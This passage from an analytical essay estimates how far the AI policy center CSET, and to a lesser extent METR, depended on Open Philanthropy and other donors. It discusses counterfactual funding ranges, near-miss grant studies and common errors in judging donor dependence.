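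So judging by what these donors have actually given, replacing the first grant would have taken nearly the maximum from every one of them, committed before CSET had published anything. But like SFF's small grants to groups that Open Philanthropy supported, these gifts may understate what the donors would have given in Open Philanthropy's absence.

### Offers and alternatives

Neither CSET nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published a list of the other donors Matheny approached. Georgetown's fundraising office or Hewlett's program staff might know who they were. Emails and committee notes from 2018 would be better evidence than interviews today, since a donor can easily say now that it would have backed a center that turned out well. Withheld offers are the hardest to find, because a foundation that heard about the $55 million had no reason to write down that it would otherwise have offered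 $5 million.

The founders' alternatives are better documented. Ben Buchanan already taught at Georgetown and had published a book about cybersecurity and international conflict. William Hannas had analyzed Chinese science and technology for the CIA. Toner had been interested in AI and national security for several years, and was studying China's AI industry in Beijing when the job came up. They would probably have kept working on related questions, but in different places and without a shared data team.

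A smaller center is quite plausible. Toner recalls that when the founders described a whole organization devoted to technology and security, people asked, "Like, four people?" If each employee cost $250,000 a year, which is a guess, four would have cost $1 million a year, which a donor like Hewlett could easily have afforded. Georgetown was starting its technology initiative and already employed Buchanan. But the initiative may also have depended on the big grant, and a former head of an intelligence research agency might not have wanted to run an office of four.

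### A range for CSET

An investigator can use explicit guesses to estimate a rough range for the chance that another donor would have paid. Suppose five other donors could have paid $55 million in 2019, and each had a 1–3% chance of doing so. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one paid would be about 5–14% (1 − 0.99⁵ to 1 − 0.97⁵). It would be lower if the donors shared the same doubts about a new center, and higher if several might have split the cost.

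| What would have existed without Open Philanthropy's grant | Rough chance |
|---|---|
| A Georgetown center with about $11 million a year, open by the end of 2019 | 5–15% |
| A Georgetown center with $1–2 million a year, open by the end of 2021 | 30–60% |
| Much of the same kind of work at other Washington think tanks by 2025 | 60–90% |

These numbers are judgments, and they could change a lot if, for example, someone found a 2018 letter in which Hewlett offered $20 million. But the rows differ so much that the choice of claim matters more than the exact numbers. Open Philanthropy is very probably the reason CSET opened in 2019 at the size it did. It is much less clear that Georgetown would have no center on the subject today without Open Philanthropy.

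The last row relies partly on Toner's observation that RAND, a large research organization, now has a major program on technology and security, and that another think tank has taken up translations and data graphics, which were central to CSET's approach. She thinks CSET helped inspire these changes. If so, they might have happened later without CSET. Coefficient Giving notes that Open Philanthropy has also funded RAND's work on AI security, so the chance would be lower under joint removal.

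### Does CSET still depend on Open Philanthropy?

Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million for CSET in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing the three grants to about $102 million. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* gives a slightly lower total, $97 million, and says Open Philanthropy funded the center almost entirely in those years. If the size bands on CSET's donor list cover its whole history, everyone else has given between $8 million and $66 million, so Open Philanthropy has supplied between 61% and 93% of all donations.

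CSET could hardly have replaced such a donor in 2021, when it had more than 50 full-time staff. But in its annual report, CSET (2026) thanks 13 donors for gifts made in 2025, and Open Philanthropy isn't among them. Falls and Google.org each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, NobleReach, Hewlett and the Smith Richardson Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and the other seven gave less.

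The lowest amounts in each band add up to $2.4 million, enough to pay for about ten people at the guessed cost of $250,000 each. The true total could be much higher because the top band has no upper limit. Open Philanthropy's three grants averaged about $15 million a year from 2019 through 2025.

The list covers gifts made in 2025, not the money CSET spent that year. CSET's 2021 agreement with Open Philanthropy ran until 2025, so it may have been spending mostly old grants. The list therefore doesn't establish that CSET could already operate without Open Philanthropy. To find out, an investigator would need CSET's 2026 budget, its unspent balance, and any promises for 2027.

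CSET was still starting new projects in 2026, and other donors could evidently support a center of some size. Losing Open Philanthropy's money now would most likely make CSET smaller, and it might also change the work CSET does. Apple, Nvidia and the defense contractor Leidos all made small gifts in 2025. If CSET relied on companies like these, it might find it harder to convince people that its research on chips and military technology was independent.

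### METR and its several donors

METR, which tests whether AI models are dangerous, has a very different funding record. Its first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a joint funding initiative at the conference organization TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a project with RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

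METR also thanks individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Longview Philanthropy, SFF, a British government institute, and others. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is on the list. The claim that METR exists because of Open Philanthropy would therefore need evidence of indirect funding, or of early support for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project.

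Some donors on a long list can matter much more than others. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR, equal to about 3% of METR's funding from the Audacious Project, and $428,000 of that was a matching pledge. METR doesn't publish the amounts most of its donors gave. Applying the same seven steps to METR, with the Audacious Project as the missing donor, might show that METR's growth depended heavily on that funding.

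In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an appeal for donations, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR competes with AI companies for staff and that fundraising constrained its recruiting "to some degree." She didn't say that METR would close. At the time, METR was willing to take gifts from ordinary employees of AI companies as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses gifts from any employee of a frontier AI company. Since METR can turn away such rich donors, it probably has others.

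### Comparing winners with near misses

The seven steps give a judgment about one organization. The best statistical evidence would come from comparing many applicants that narrowly won a grant from the same funder with many that narrowly missed one. If the funder scores applications and funds those above a cutoff, the applicants just above and just below it should be nearly alike except for the grant. Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity design*.

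Funders don't always follow their own scores, so the difference in outcomes has to be divided by the difference in the share of applicants funded. Suppose 90% of applicants just above the cutoff get a grant, and so do 10% of those just below it. If the first group goes on to publish 0.8 more papers per person, the estimated effect of a grant is 0.8 ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or one paper.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years. That was an increase of 7%, which implies about 14 publications without the grant. Their explanation is that research funding is competitive, and many scientists who lost one grant found money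 elsewhere.

The comparison between funded and rejected applicants measures what changes when one funder turns an applicant down and everyone is free to look for another. The grants that rejected applicants get elsewhere are therefore part of the answer when testing dependence on one donor. They are a problem only for studying what research money achieves, because they hide what would happen to a scientist with no money at all.

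A small difference in publications doesn't prove that unsuccessful applicants replaced the money, though. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared successful and unsuccessful British applicants, weighting them to make the two groups similar. It found no significant difference in publications or citations, but the successful applicants later raised considerably more research income (about 0.6 standard deviations), so the others had apparently kept publishing with less money. A study of nonprofits should therefore track income, staff and closures as well as output, as the UK lottery study did for income and survival.

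### Why is there no such study for AI safety?

Nobody seems to have published a near-miss study of AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy's staff seek out many of its grantees themselves, so the grantees don't all compete in one scored round. Funders also rarely publish the applications they reject.

The field is also small. Suppose a researcher found 20 groups that had narrowly won a grant and 20 that had narrowly missed, and that 90% of the winners and 70% of the losers survived for three years. The difference of 20 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 44 points, which is compatible with the grants making no difference or saving nearly half the groups. With 200 groups on each side, the interval would be about 12 to 28 points.

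SFF is probably the best place to start, because the S-process already records its recommenders' numbers for each applicant. A researcher would need:

- every application, including the rejected ones, with the amount requested
- the recommenders' numbers from before the final decision, and any recusals
- each applicant's income by donor and date, for several years before and after
- the applicant's other funding requests, and the replies
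- what became of the organization, its staff and its projects

Some grantees could easily supply part of this data. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. Rejected applicants have less reason to publish their accounts, so the funder would probably have to collect their data confidentially.

Even a good study would tell us little about CSET, because a near-miss comparison applies to borderline applicants, and Open Philanthropy considered CSET an exceptional opportunity that it didn't expect to see again for some time. The study also couldn't show what would happen if the funder left the whole field. In such a small field, the applicants that win grants and those that narrowly miss out also affect each other. If a winner's other donors move their money to an applicant that missed out, the grant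 helps both organizations, and the comparison understates the grant's effect.

### Common errors

Fundraising appeals are poor evidence of how close an organization is to closing. In CSET's annual report, Toner tells donors, "We can't do it without your support." Such lines are ordinary in donor letters, and an investigator shouldn't treat this one as evidence that CSET would close. The organization's reserves, fixed costs and smallest-ever operating budget are better evidence. An appeal is more useful if it includes a closure threshold, because others can check that against the accounts.

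Funders' accounts of their own importance need the same care. Open Philanthropy has described CSET as "incubated by our January 2019 support," and Georgetown University announced in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that the grant "is creating" the center. Both descriptions are fair, since the money paid for the launch, but neither addresses who else might have paid. Founders have the opposite bias. Toner's letter begins "When we founded CSET in 2019" and never mentions Open Philanthropy.

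Sources that agree may not be independent either. CSET's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's grant page before it went online, and Wiblin disclosed that CSET's largest donor also funded 80,000 Hours, which produced the interview with Toner. These ties don't make the sources wrong, but an investigator who wants to know whether Matheny had another offer should also ask someone with no connection to the grant.

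Organizations that survived are much easier to find than those that closed, and the survivors may have been unusual from the start. *Early-career setback and future career impact* describes a similar problem with scientists. If an early failure drives out the less determined ones, the rest may do especially well, and an observer could wrongly conclude that failure had helped them. Someone who interviews only groups that outlived a lost grant will hear mostly from the best fundraisers. An evaluator can avoid this bias by listing every group that had or requested a grant in a given year, then finding out what happened to each.

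A donor's money is easy to miss when it passes through an intermediary. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used to fund university AI safety groups directly. It closed that program and handed the funding of most of them to Kairos, an organization that supports such groups, saying that it valued the groups as much as before but that Kairos could give organizers more active help. A student group's records might now list only Kairos, so an investigator would also have to check who funds Kairos. If the group gets 80% of its money from Kairos, and Kairos gets 75% of its money from Coefficient, then 60% of the group's budget traces back to Coefficient. The group wouldn't necessarily lose that 60% if Coefficient left, because Kairos might protect this group and drop another.

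Intermediaries can also make an organization look richer than it is. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure itself and about $1.2 million for four other projects for which Lightcone was the receiving charity, including John Wentworth's research and the website AI Lab Watch. Someone who looked up only the receiving charity's name would credit Lightcone with nearly twice as much support as SFF had recommended for it, and might miss the four projects altogether.
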